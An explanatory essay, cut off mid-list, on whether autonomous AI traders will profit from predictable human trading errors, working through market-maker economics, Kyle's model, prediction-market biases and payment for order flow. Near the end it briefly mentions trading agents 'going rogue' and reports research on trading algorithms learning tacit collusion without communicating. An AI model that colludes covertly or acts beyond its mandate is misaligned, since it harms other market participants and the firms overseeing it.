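# Whether AI agents will systematically profit from predictable human error in markets

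## How one trader's mistake becomes another's profit

A predictable error is a trading mistake that recurs often enough for someone else to forecast it and trade against it. For example, gamblers overpay for unlikely winners, and small investors buy whatever was in the news the day before. In recent years, autonomous AI traders have begun to trade alongside people. These systems decide for themselves what to buy and sell, and are usually built on language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text). Whether they will profit consistently from human error depends partly on what they can do, and partly on much older questions about where trading profits come from and who pays them.

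### Offers, takers and the spread

Most modern markets keep a running list of offers, called the order book. A trader who adds an offer to the list, stating a price and a quantity, and waits for someone to accept it is called the maker. A trader who accepts the best offer already on the list, and so trades immediately, is called the taker.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on real-world events. On 7 May 2025, six days before the US government published its inflation figure for April, a "Yes" contract that would pay $1 if prices had risen by more than 0.3% that month cost 32 cents. The "No" contract, which would pay $1 if they had not, cost 72 cents. Anyone who bought both would have spent $1.04 to receive $1. The extra 4 cents is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which one can buy right now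 and the price at which one can sell. Buying "No" at 72 cents amounts to selling "Yes" at 28, so a person who bought "Yes" at 32 and sold it immediately would have got 28 back.

Some traders make a living from that gap. A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, in this example at 28 and 32 cents, and earns 4 cents whenever one customer sells and another buys. But a market maker tends to lose money to informed traders, who estimate an asset's value better than the current price does. Suppose an economist has worked out that inflation will almost certainly come in high. If the economist buys at 32 cents, the market maker has sold something worth perhaps 90 cents. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008) describes a market maker's standing offers as a free option for anyone with better information. Economists call the resulting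 losses adverse selection. The spread has to be wide enough for market makers to cover these losses with what they earn from other customers.

So the business runs on "everybody else", and it matters a good deal who they are and why they trade.

### Errors that repeat

Traders price unlikely outcomes too high and likely ones too low, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Overpaying for long shots may be the oldest error on record, and *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) cites research on it from 1949. A contract that costs 8 cents and pays $1 is fairly priced only if the event happens 8 times in 100. If it happens 6 times in 100, the buyer loses a quarter of the stake on average, and the seller collects it. On Polymarket, the large prediction market covered in the paper, purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, but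 that estimate is imprecise and changes sign when the contracts are grouped differently.

Retail traders, individuals who trade their own money through a broker or an app, tend to buy stocks that are in the news. The day after a stock's price moves sharply, more of them buy it than sell it. Barber and Odean (2008) confirmed this pattern in *All That Glitters* and offered an explanation. Buyers have thousands of stocks to search through and notice the ones that stand out, while sellers usually look only at the handful they own. Attention therefore affects buying much more than selling.

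Many investors sell winning stocks and keep losing ones. Someone who owns one share that is up $10 and another that is down $10 sells the first to lock in the gain and holds the second in the hope of breaking even. But the purchase price has no bearing on what either share will do next. If enough holders of a rising stock sell to lock in gains, they can keep its price below its value for a while, and a buyer who holds the stock until the price catches up earns the difference.

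Another mistake is trading too often. Someone who replaces an entire $10,000 account twenty times a year, at a cost of 0.1% each time, loses $200 a year. The market maker profits by collecting the spread, without needing to outguess the trader.

Many bad trades have no shared direction. One person misreads a chart and buys, another misreads it and sells, and a third sells to pay for a roof repair. Economists call these people noise traders because they trade on something other than information about value. Bouchaud and colleagues list the usual motives as a need for cash, a wish to reduce risk, or a habit such as chasing trends. Some models treat noise traders' orders as random, so that a buy is as likely as a sell. Others give noise traders biased beliefs, so that they make errors in the same direction. Both kinds of noise trader can lose money, though in different ways, and only the second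 kind makes errors whose direction others could forecast.

### Black's argument that markets need noise

The economist Fischer Black argued in *Noise* (1986) that without noise traders there would hardly be a market.

Suppose everyone who trades a company's shares does so on information. Someone with an insight into the company wants to buy, but realises that anyone willing to sell must have an insight too. One of them must be wrong, and if each allows for what the other may know, that person declines to trade. People would still hold shares and adjust their overall exposure through funds and index contracts, but they would rarely trade a single company's shares. Black added that with so little trading in single companies, there would be no practical way to price the funds and index contracts either, since these are bundles of single companies.

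In Black's account, the market works because some people trade on noise as if it were information, or just like to trade. They are willing to take the other side of informed traders' trades even though they would be better off staying out. This makes it profitable to have information, and even to spend money acquiring it. Most of the time, information traders as a group gain at the expense of noise traders as a group.

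In Black's account, more noise trading leads to more frequent trades and higher profits for informed traders, but it also moves prices farther from value. Informed traders do not remove all the noise because an edge does not guarantee a profit, a larger position carries more risk, and they can never be sure that their information is not already in the price. Black compared the noise in a stock's price to the path of a drunk who wanders farther and farther from the starting point, though informed traders push the price back harder the farther it strays. He therefore defined an efficient market loosely, as one where price is more than half of value and less than twice value, and he thought almost all markets meet this test at least 90% of the time.

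That leaves a lot of room for error. Black also warned that returns are so erratic that it is hard to prove which traders are informed and which are losing. The same problem affects every later attempt to measure who profits from whose mistakes.

### Kyle's model, with numbers

Black makes his argument in words, but Kyle (1985) had already put a similar one into equations in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. The one-round version is simple enough to work through by hand.

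Everyone expects a single asset to be worth $50, and its true value follows a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $2. One informed trader learns the true value exactly. Noise traders' orders are random and independent of the value, and their net total averages zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Market makers see the total of all the orders but not who placed them. They set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total, and competition holds their average profit at zero.

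In equilibrium the price moves in a straight line with the total order. Write λ (lambda) for the price impact, the dollars by which each extra share moves the price. If the true value is v and the informed trader buys x shares, the expected profit is

x × (v − 50 − λx).

Each additional share earns the informed trader the gap between value and price, but it also raises the price of all the others. The trader therefore maximizes profit by choosing x = (v − 50) / (2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to the true value.

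The market makers know that the informed trader reasons this way, so λ has to make their prices right on average. The λ that does this is the standard deviation of value divided by twice the standard deviation of noise orders, 2 / (2 × 1,000), or $0.001 a share. The informed trader then trades 500 shares for every dollar of mispricing, so the informed orders have a standard deviation of 500 × 2 = 1,000 shares, the same as the noise. Market makers who see net buying of 1,000 shares should therefore attribute half of it to the informed trader. Since 500 informed shares imply a value $1 above the expected $50, they charge $51, which is also the price that λ = $0.001 gives.

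| True value | Informed trader's order | Average price paid or received | Informed trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | sell 1,000 | $49.00 | $1,000 |
| $50 | none | – | $0 |
| $51 | buy 500 | $50.50 | $250 |
| $52 | buy 1,000 | $51.00 | $1,000 |
| $54 | buy 2,000 | $52.00 | $4,000 |

The informed trader's average gain over all the values the asset might take is half the product of the two standard deviations, or ½ × $2 × 1,000 = $1,000.

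The noise traders pay the informed trader's profit. When they happen to buy 1,000 shares in total, their own buying raises the price by $1, and they overpay by $1 on each share. When they happen to sell 1,000, they push the price down by $1 and receive too little. They lose more when the total is larger, and their average loss is λ times the variance of their orders, 0.001 × 1,000², which is again $1,000. They provide what Kyle calls camouflage, and they lose because their orders look to the market makers as though they might be informed, not because they are wrong about anything in particular.

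Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*, proved that this is the model's only equilibrium, a question that had been open for general strategies. Their proof relies on the fact that, whatever strategy the informed trader follows, the noise traders' expected loss cannot exceed the equilibrium amount ($1,000 in the example) as long as market makers price correctly for that strategy. The result depends on the model's bell curves.

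If the noise doubles to 2,000 shares, λ halves, the informed trader trades twice as much, and the gain doubles to $2,000. The price stays just as close to the asset's value, because half of the informed trader's private information reaches it either way. Black predicted that more noise would make prices less accurate. He attributed the difference between his prediction and Kyle's result to his noise traders' habit of mistaking noise for information. Kyle attributed it to risk, noting that his result would disappear if the informed trader disliked risk. It would be unwise to treat either explanation as settled by theory, because how much risk people will take to bet against error depends on them and their money.

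Kyle's model is simpler than real markets, so it is a better guide to where the profit comes from than to how large it is. Bouchaud and colleagues object that the informed trader has unlimited money and knows the final value perfectly, and that the model needs a closing date on which everyone is paid that value. They also point out that the model's price moves toward whatever value the informed trader believes in, even if that belief is wrong. The model has only one informed trader, whereas several with the same information would compete and keep less of the profit.

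### From random noise to predictable error

Noise traders in Kyle's model trade at random, so nobody can profit by forecasting their trades. To see what predictability adds to the example, suppose the asset has been in the news and noise traders now buy an average of 500 more shares than they sell, for no good reason. Suppose neither the market makers nor the informed trader has noticed. The extra buying raises the average price to $50.50, while the average value is still $50.

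A forecaster who has noticed the habit can make money by selling, even without knowing anything about the asset. The most profitable order is 250 shares, which lowers the average price to $50.25 and earns 25 cents a share, or $62.50. The forecaster's sales also reduce the noise traders' loss from $250 to $125. The market makers, who had been collecting the full $250 by accident, get the other $62.50.

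If the market makers do notice the mistake and compete with one another, they subtract the expected 500 shares before setting the price, so the average price returns to $50. The noise traders keep making the same mistake, but it costs them nothing beyond the original $1,000. Evidence that people make errors, even perfectly predictable ones, therefore does not by itself show that anyone profits from them.

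Market makers on Kalshi seem to profit from other traders' mistakes. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades there and found that traders systematically overbet "Yes" in markets that mostly settle "No". The surplus from this habit offsets market makers' losses to informed traders, and it helps explain why spreads are only modestly wider in the markets where informed trading moves prices more.

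### Who pays whom

In a prediction market, one trader might pay 32 cents for "Yes" while another pays 68 cents for "No", and whoever is right receives the dollar. Before fees, their gains and losses sum to zero. The same is true of derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the price of something else. For example, the buyer of an option gains what the seller loses. After fees, the traders as a group lose money.

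Average percentage returns can hide the transfer of money from one trader to another. Bürgi and colleagues report an average return of about minus 20% across Kalshi contracts. Fees explain part of that, and the rest comes from averaging percentages of stakes that differ in size. When a 5-cent "Yes" loses, its buyer loses 100% and the buyer of the 95-cent "No" gains about 5% before fees. The two returns average about minus 47%, even though the "No" buyer gained the same 5 cents that the "Yes" buyer lost.

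Stocks are different because companies earn money and pay it out, so everyone who holds shares can gain at once. Researchers therefore measure stock-trading losses against a benchmark, usually the return on the whole market. An investor who earned 6% when the market returned 10% has lost 4 percentage points by this measure, even though the account grew. Before costs, all investors in a market together earn the market's return, so if one group earns less than that, another must earn more. Alpha is the return beyond what exposure to the general market and to common investment styles explains, and a trader who profits from other people's errors should earn some.

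### Trading algorithms and autonomous AI traders

Machines already collect much of the profit from other traders' mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose computers post and cancel offers within tiny fractions of a second, had taken over market making on most trading venues. Their programs, called trading algorithms, place orders by rules or models that the firms designed, in markets and with strategies and limits that people chose. A typical algorithm might post a bid and an offer a cent either side of a reference price and cancel both when a related market moves.

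An autonomous AI trader receives an account and an objective, then decides for itself how to pursue that objective. It might read the news, decide that a prediction market on a court ruling is mispriced, and place the bet. Aldridge treats software agents built on language models as a separate, later wave of automation that is still under way. The line between these agents and other automated trading is not always clear, because some firms train their systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and these systems vary in how much they decide for themselves.

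Most of the data on machines that profit from people concern trading algorithms rather than AI agents. These data can show that a fast, well-funded firm can profit from human error, but not whether an AI agent could do so unaided and still make money after costs.

There are four views on what AI traders will do with human error. The first is that they will specialise in exploiting it, because errors are plentiful and patient software can collect small gains from many of them. The second is that competition will remove the profit, as it does in the example when market makers notice the extra 500 shares. The third is that mistaken traders survive, and that betting against them is risky because they can push a price further from value before it corrects. The fourth, an ecological view borrowed from biology, is that the profit rises and falls with the mix of strategies in the market, so it shrinks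 as more traders pursue it. These views differ on whether the errors persist, who profits if they do, how widely competition spreads the gain, possibly back to the people who err, and whether AI agents are any good at exploiting errors.

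## The case that AI traders will specialise in human mistakes

The argument that AI traders will specialise in exploiting human error starts from a difficulty: every profitable trade needs someone on the losing side, and careful people try not to take it.

### Why informed traders avoid one another

Black's claim that informed people would hardly trade with each other already had a proof. In *Information, trade and common knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) imagined a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They showed that, under certain conditions, the trader could not profit by speculating on it, a result now called the no-trade theorem.

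Traders who dislike risk will not trade on private news at all if four demanding conditions hold. Nobody in the market enjoys risk for its own sake. The traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, so anyone who wanted insurance against a bad harvest has it. They agree on how to interpret any given piece of news, even if they disagree about how the harvest will turn out. And when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds it acceptable, meaning that each of them knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

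Milgrom and Stokey's numerical example can be recast as a bet on a harvest. Ann and Ben consider betting $1 each, and Ann wins if the harvest is good. The crop has a grade from 1 to 5, and each of them knows the grade only roughly.

| Grade | Probability of the grade | Chance of a good harvest | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
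| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the grade is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest two-thirds likely, so she wants to bet. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest two-thirds likely, so he wants to bet too. If neither thinks any further, they make the bet.

But Ann can ask what Ben would do if the grade were 4. He would know only that it was 4 or 5. He would realise that Ann would know the grade if it were 5 and would refuse to bet, so he would infer from her willingness to bet that it was 4, where he would probably lose. He would therefore turn the bet down. So if Ben accepts, the grade must be 3 and the bet is a coin toss. Ann has nothing to gain, and she declines if she dislikes risk even slightly. Milgrom and Stokey credit a colleague with naming this result the "Groucho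 Marx Theorem", after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

Each condition that fails leaves room for a trade. A farmer who still needs insurance will knowingly pay for it. Someone who misreads the news, or never wonders why the other side is so eager to trade, will accept a bad bet without knowing it. A trader who wants to profit should therefore look for such counterparties and avoid other people like Ann.

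### Beating the price

Having found such a counterparty, a trader needs to know which side to take. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how good a forecast has to be. (Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.) For a trader who sizes each bet by a particular rule,

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much more accurate the forecast is than the price on a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a probability. Divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. The liquidity loss arises because each extra contract costs more than the last, as in Kyle's model. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, a forecast that is more accurate than the price always has a positive expected profit. The forecaster only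 needs to be closer to the true probability than the market is.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells at 10 cents, and the event's true probability is 8%. A forecaster who says 7% is one point off, while the price is two points off. The forecaster sells and earns an average of 2 cents a contract before costs. That comes to $2 over 100 sales, of which 50 cents is due to accuracy and $1.50 to divergence under the formula. A forecaster who says 2% is much less accurate than the price but would also sell, and would earn the same 2 cents a contract.

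With more than two outcomes, the size of each bet also matters. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, three outcomes cost 10, 89 and 1 cents, and their true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. A forecaster who says 61%, 39% and 0% is badly wrong, but less wrong than the market. If this forecaster bets only on the first outcome, where the disagreement is largest, the bet loses an average of 5 cents a contract. When accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the rule is to trade each outcome in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. Under this rule, the forecaster also sells about as many contracts on the second outcome as they buy on the first, gains an average of 79 cents on each one sold, and comes out well ahead. Gu and colleagues proved that this is essentially the only kind of rule that profits whenever the forecast is better than the price.

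A trader who studies human error can improve on the market price without knowing anything about the event. If long shots have sold for too much in the past, the trader's forecast can simply be the market price minus a point or two. That forecast includes all the information in the price, plus one fact about the people trading. The strategy works only while the bias persists, and only when the forecast falls outside the bid-ask spread. If the best bid is 9 cents and the best offer is 11, a forecast of 9.5 gives no reason to buy or sell.

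### From 2 cents to an income

The seller of the 10-cent contract risks 90 cents and expects to gain 2 cents. A single sale is a gamble, because the seller loses 90 cents about one time in twelve and otherwise makes 10 cents.

Suppose the trader makes 1,000 such sales on unrelated events. The expected gain is $20 on $900 at risk. The standard deviation of one sale is √(0.08 × 0.92), or about 27 cents. For independent sales it grows with the square root of their number, so for 1,000 sales it is about $8.60. The trader loses money only if more than 100 of the contracts pay out, which happens about 1% of the time, since the expected number is 80. If the contracts settle within a week and the trader repeats this fifty times a year, the expected gain is $1,000 a year on the same $900.

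This arithmetic depends heavily on the events being unrelated. If all 1,000 contracts were on one event, the seller would make $100 or lose $900. A correlation of only 0.05 between every pair of contracts raises the standard deviation from $8.60 to about $61, three times the expected gain. A trader who sells long shots on forty races in one election may have far fewer than forty independent bets.

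The trader also has to know that the true probability is 8%, not 10%. In a record of 1,000 past contracts, the share that paid out has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, so a two-point bias is only just distinguishable from luck. A fee of half a cent a contract would take another quarter of the gain. Specialists therefore need many small bets, a long record to learn from and low costs, and software is well suited to providing all three.

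### Three ways to collect

**Quoting prices to biased customers.** A trader can profit from mistaken customers by posting prices and waiting for them to trade. If customers keep buying a contract worth 8 cents, a market maker can offer it at 10 and bid 7, and most of the trades will be sales at 10. The market maker needs to know which way customers lean, but needs little opinion about the event itself. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes this business on Kalshi. Kalshi advertises that its users bet against one another, but most of its market makers are sophisticated trading institutions. They include an affiliate of the company, and outside firms receive exclusive perks in return for quoting.

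Traders can profit by forecasting other people's orders and trading ahead of them. Retail investors, for example, tend to buy stocks that moved sharply the day before. Suppose one such stock closes at $50, and earlier cases suggest that their buying will lift it to $50.20 the next morning. A trader who buys at the close and sells into the morning's orders at that price makes 20 cents a share, whether the company is really worth $40 or $60. The trader only has to predict the next price, which Gu and colleagues note can be observed, unlike the true probability. Brokers are not allowed to trade ahead of their own customers' orders, but anyone can use public data to forecast what retail investors will buy.

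A trader can profit from a mispriced asset by selling it if it is too expensive, or buying it if it is too cheap, and holding the position until the price corrects. This requires no forecast of anyone's orders, but it ties up money in the meantime. Prediction markets suit the method because their contracts settle, often within days. Shares have no settlement date, and mistaken buyers may push an overpriced share even higher.

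### Paying for customers who know little

Trading firms already pay to trade with uninformed customers. When someone in the United States buys a share through an app, the broker usually sends the order to a firm called a wholesaler instead of an exchange. The wholesaler buys from one retail customer, sells to another and earns the spread. It often passes part of the spread to the broker, a practice known as payment for order flow.

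The firms want these orders because they carry little information. Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner (2023), in *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape*, used execution reports for US shares from 2019 to 2022 to estimate what informed orders cost dealers, measured by how far the price moves against the dealer in the five minutes after a trade. The cost was 36.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for orders sent to wholesalers and 52.7 on exchanges.

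Wholesalers gave customers back 24% of the quoted spread, compared with 3% on exchanges. For S&P 500 companies, they gave back 47%. Of each dollar of spread, the broker received 1 cent and the wholesaler kept 75. On Dyhrberg and colleagues' figures, later price movements cost the wholesaler about 53 of those 75 cents, leaving a little over 20 for other costs and profit. Global Trading's *US market makers improved retail equity pricing by $3.2bn compared with exchanges* reports that customers saved that amount at four large firms in the year to January 2025.

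So the people these firms look for often get a better price than they would on an exchange. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because exchange spreads have to cover dealers' losses to informed traders and might be narrower if the uninformed orders went there too. Dyhrberg and colleagues concluded that such a move would most likely leave retail traders worse off, since dealers would charge them for the information in institutions' orders.

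How much customers get back depends on how hard the wholesalers compete. In *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) placed about 150,000 small trades, mostly of around $100, through six brokers. Within a single broker, the difference in cost between the most expensive and cheapest wholesalers ranged from 42% to 151% of the average. Four of the brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, and tended to send more to the more expensive wholesalers. Always picking the previous month's cheapest wholesaler would have cut costs by 34%. When the trading firm Jane Street began competing for orders from the broker Robinhood, the existing wholesalers cut their costs to customers by an average of 14%. Dyhrberg and colleagues had found no such fall, but they used market-wide data, and Jane Street had started with different brokers at different times.

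Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, sent 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts and found that buying and then selling a share cost from 0.07% to 0.46%, depending on the account. Payments to brokers did not explain the difference, because wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. Levy also ran a randomised experiment, and concluded in *Payment for Order Flow and Price Improvement* that the payments are neither clearly good nor clearly bad for customers. European regulators have disagreed too. Germany's found that small orders got better prices on venues that pay for them, while Dutch and Spanish studies reached different conclusions, according to Oxera's *Payment for Order Flow and a consolidated tape* (2022). The research that Dyhrberg and colleagues review broadly agrees that options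 traders get less of the spread back than share traders, and that brokers have reason to steer people towards options because they earn more there.

This is good evidence that firms will pay to trade with people who know little. It is weaker evidence that they seek out mistakes, because a wholesaler is just as happy to trade with someone selling shares to repair a roof as with someone who has misread a chart.

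### What AI could add

The essayist Scott Alexander made the case for AI specialists in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If AI forecasters become clearly better than any human, he expects people to stop making money consistently on prediction markets, and bots to compete with one another at "collecting money from dumb sports fans". He thought the best systems at the time were only about as good as the best human forecasters, but some were already making money, partly because they work faster and more diligently. A skilled person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to model it, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do the same work on hundreds of markets a week.

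By his figures, one company's AI forecast took five minutes and cost him $8. Suppose a small market is mispriced by 2 cents, as in the example above, and will absorb $3,000 at 90 cents a contract. The expected gain is about $67. That is poor pay for a day of an expert's time, but a trader who spent $8 on an AI forecast could expect to keep about $59. AI forecasts therefore make it worthwhile to trade on errors that were once too small for anyone to bother with.

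Cheap AI labour could also make it worthwhile to study individual accounts. Wholesalers already give different prices to different brokers, and a system that read every account's history could in principle sort customers much more finely. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can see which accounts keep losing and what they buy. On an ordinary order book, though, a market maker cannot choose who accepts its offers. Identifying losing accounts is therefore most valuable to a firm that deals with them directly or can make the opposite trades quickly enough.

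Software can also run all the time. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) identifies discipline as the main advantage of AI agents, since emotion and fatigue do not affect them. It reports that 74–89% of retail traders lose money, for the same behavioural reasons in every market cycle. But it recommends that retail investors use such agents themselves, which would leave fewer mistakes to exploit. In Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets*, Stephen Harbeck describes the winners as people with AI that analyses, places and closes bets at any hour. He cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that fewer than 2,000 Polymarket accounts took most of the profits, but the figures do not show that AI earned those profits.

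Specialists would also need a steady supply of mistakes, and the platforms have a reason to provide it. Gizmodo reported in February 2026 that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and an investor in Polymarket, saw nothing wrong with taking money from people with "dumb opinions". But he worried that a platform that depends on such people will look for more of them.

This case assumes that AI agents do not make the same mistakes as people, and experiments have produced conflicting results on that. AI traders reproduced familiar human biases in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), but most of the AI traders in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) kept prices close to true value.

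### The objection that trading firms already do this

The argument so far applies to other professional traders as well as AI. Wholesalers handle most small US retail orders and professional firms quote most of the prices on Kalshi, and both did so before language models had trading accounts. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) also makes the point that most users end up competing with professionals. If firms with fast computers and good data already profit from human mistakes, AI agents may have little left to gain.

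The objection is strongest in shares, where an AI agent would find few neglected stocks to move into. Brokers judge wholesalers on the whole range of stocks, so they have to quote good prices even in small companies they might prefer to avoid. In the smallest third of the companies outside the S&P 500, Dyhrberg and colleagues found that wholesalers handled 64% of the volume in their data, twice their share in the largest companies.

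It is weaker in prediction markets, which list large numbers of small, short-lived contracts on unrelated subjects. A trading firm can automate its quotes on all of them, but pricing a contract on a court ruling or a local election properly requires reading about it, which AI can do cheaply. The most defensible version of this view is therefore the modest claim that AI extends an existing business to errors that were too small or scattered to be worth a professional's time.

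Trading firms could extend it themselves. The trading-desk staff interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) do not expect that to happen soon, citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. The first concern applies to any firm with a lot of money to lose, but relationships matter little when the customer is a stranger buying a 10-cent contract on an exchange.

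Small operators have been less cautious. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He said it could not do the same again, because it had already taken the easy money and other people with similar systems were starting to compete with him for the rest.

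## The case that competition will remove the profit

If several people's systems can spot the same mistake, they will compete to trade against it until little profit is left. On this view, people can keep making the mistake indefinitely without others profiting much from it.

The contract from the last section is worth 8 cents and sells for 10. If only one seller has noticed the mistake, that seller can keep charging 10. But if a rival offers the contract at 9.9 cents, buyers go there first, the original seller cuts to 9.8, and so on until the price barely covers the expected payout and the fee, which is about 8.5 cents if the fee is half a cent. The buyer may still believe that the contract is worth 12 cents, but pays the market price, just as a shopper who would happily pay $10 for a pint of milk pays the price on the shelf. The buyer's average loss falls from 20% of the stake to about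 6%, all of which is the fee.

Mistaken traders may also run out of money and leave the market, but this argument does not need them to.

### Orders that everyone can see coming

Admati and Pfleiderer showed in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991) that announcing a large order in advance typically makes it cheaper to fill, even though one might expect other traders to buy first and resell at a higher price. The announcement identifies the order as one that carries no private information, so other traders don't have to charge for the risk that the buyer knows something they don't. It also gives them time to bring money and opposite orders to the market.

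In Kyle's example, noise traders lose $1,000 on average to one informed trader. Suppose two equally large, independent groups place these orders, and one starts announcing its trades. If market makers believe the announcements and compete, they fill those orders at $50, and the group's expected loss falls from $500 to zero. The informed trader now has fewer random orders to hide among, so market makers move the price further for each unannounced share, and the other group's loss rises from $500 to $707. Admati and Pfleiderer found that such announcements could help or hurt everyone else.

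A predictable mistake is like unintentionally announcing a trade in advance. If small investors reliably buy whatever was in the news yesterday, anyone with the data knows that their orders are coming and contain no new information. The main difference from a public announcement is that only a few traders may have noticed the mistake.

The profit available from a predictable error shrinks as more forecasters notice it. In the earlier example, noise traders bought 500 more shares than they sold and, when nobody had noticed, overpaid by $250 in total. One forecaster selling against them halved that loss. Four competing forecasters would sell 400 shares between them and cut the loss to $50. Ninety-nine would sell 495 shares and cut it to $2.50, and their combined profit would be slightly less than that.

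### Many traders with the same information

Competition also shrinks the profits of traders who know what an asset is worth. Suppose N traders, instead of one, learn the true value in Kyle's market. Each has to allow for the others' orders, because they all move the same price. Each trader's best order is (v − 50) / ((N + 1)λ), where v is the true value and λ is the price impact of each share. Together they move the price, on average, N/(N + 1) of the way to the true value.

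Market makers adjust λ to suit. The traders' total expected profit, which Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give as a benchmark, is then

(standard deviation of value) × (standard deviation of noise orders) × √N / (N + 1).

With standard deviations of $2 and 1,000 shares, it comes to $2,000 × √N / (N + 1).

| Informed traders | How far the price moves towards the true value | Total expected profit | Profit per trader |
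|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | 80% | $800 | $200 |
| 9 | 90% | $600 | $67 |
| 100 | 99% | about $198 | about $2 |

The noise traders' loss equals the informed traders' total profit, so they lose a fifth as much to a hundred competing informed traders as to one. The total falls slowly at first, and two informed traders still make $943 between them. Each trader's share falls much faster, and other traders decide whether to join based on that share.

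Suppose that studying the asset costs $50 a round. Eleven traders can cover that cost, but twelve cannot. The eleven make $553 in total before research costs and spend $550 on research. If AI cuts the cost to $8, the price of the forecast that Alexander described, 39 traders can take part. This total then falls to $312, and research again uses up nearly all of it. Most of the benefit of cheaper analysis therefore goes to the noise traders, although in the last section it looked like an advantage for AI specialists. The noise traders still lose some money, because their losses pay for the research.

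The calculation assumes that everyone has the same, perfect information. Dridi and Germain analysed the case where each trader's estimate contains a separate error. A trader's own error lowers their profit, but other traders' errors raise it, because rivals who are unsure of the value trade less on their estimates. With a hundred traders whose errors have a standard deviation of $2, their formula gives a total profit of about $275, compared with $198 for perfect information. If the standard deviation is $14, seven times that of the value itself, the total is about $711. For errors of any fixed size, the total still shrinks towards zero as more traders arrive, but this can take a very large number of traders.

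AI traders may have less of this protection, since many of them could be running the same model on the same news. That would make competition between them fiercer, but they could also share the same errors. Aldridge points out that markets can produce good prices from naive traders only if their errors are independent, which may not hold for agents with the same model or similar training data. In Kyle's market, competition among four traders who all wrongly believe that the asset is worth $54 would remove their profit and move the price 80% of the way to $54.

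### What happened to published stock-market patterns

Academic publishing provides something close to a test of this view. For decades, finance researchers have published patterns in stock returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, with instructions that anyone could follow. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) compared the returns of 97 published predictors in three periods: the years covered by the original studies, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication.

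Returns from the patterns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that had earned 1% a month in the original data would have earned about 0.74% a month in the gap before publication and 0.42% afterwards. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, since few outsiders could have known about the pattern yet. They attributed the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had learned of the pattern from the research.

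Later evidence makes it harder to attribute the decline in returns to publication. Patterns that computers had mined from old data, with no published study behind them, kept 51% of their original returns after the sample period, compared with 53% for published patterns. If trading by journal readers had caused most of the decline, the published patterns should have faded noticeably more. Luck in the original data may account for more of the decline than McLean and Pontiff allowed, or traders may have been finding the patterns on their own.

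More than two-fifths of the average return from these patterns survived publication, before trading costs. McLean and Pontiff found that the returns were higher in stocks that are hard to trade and have large company-specific price swings, where collecting them is expensive or risky. Some of these patterns may also be payment for taking risk, which competition would not remove. The record suggests that profits from widely known patterns shrink substantially over several years rather than vanish once people know about them.

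### Algorithms that learn to hold back

The main reply to this view is that AI traders might not compete. Two informed traders could both make more money if they both traded less, for example in Kyle's market when market makers have set their prices expecting the two to compete.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Average price | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 707 | $51.33 | $471 |
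| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 530 | $51.00 | $530 |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 530 and 795 | $51.25 | $398 and $597 |

Two competing traders earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Members of human cartels usually deal with this by talking to each other, which is illegal and leaves evidence. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs would learn to hold back without talking.

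They simulated a market with a new short-lived asset in every period, much like an option about to expire. Two programs learned the asset's true value and chose how much to trade. Three other kinds of participant took part:

- Noise traders placed random orders.
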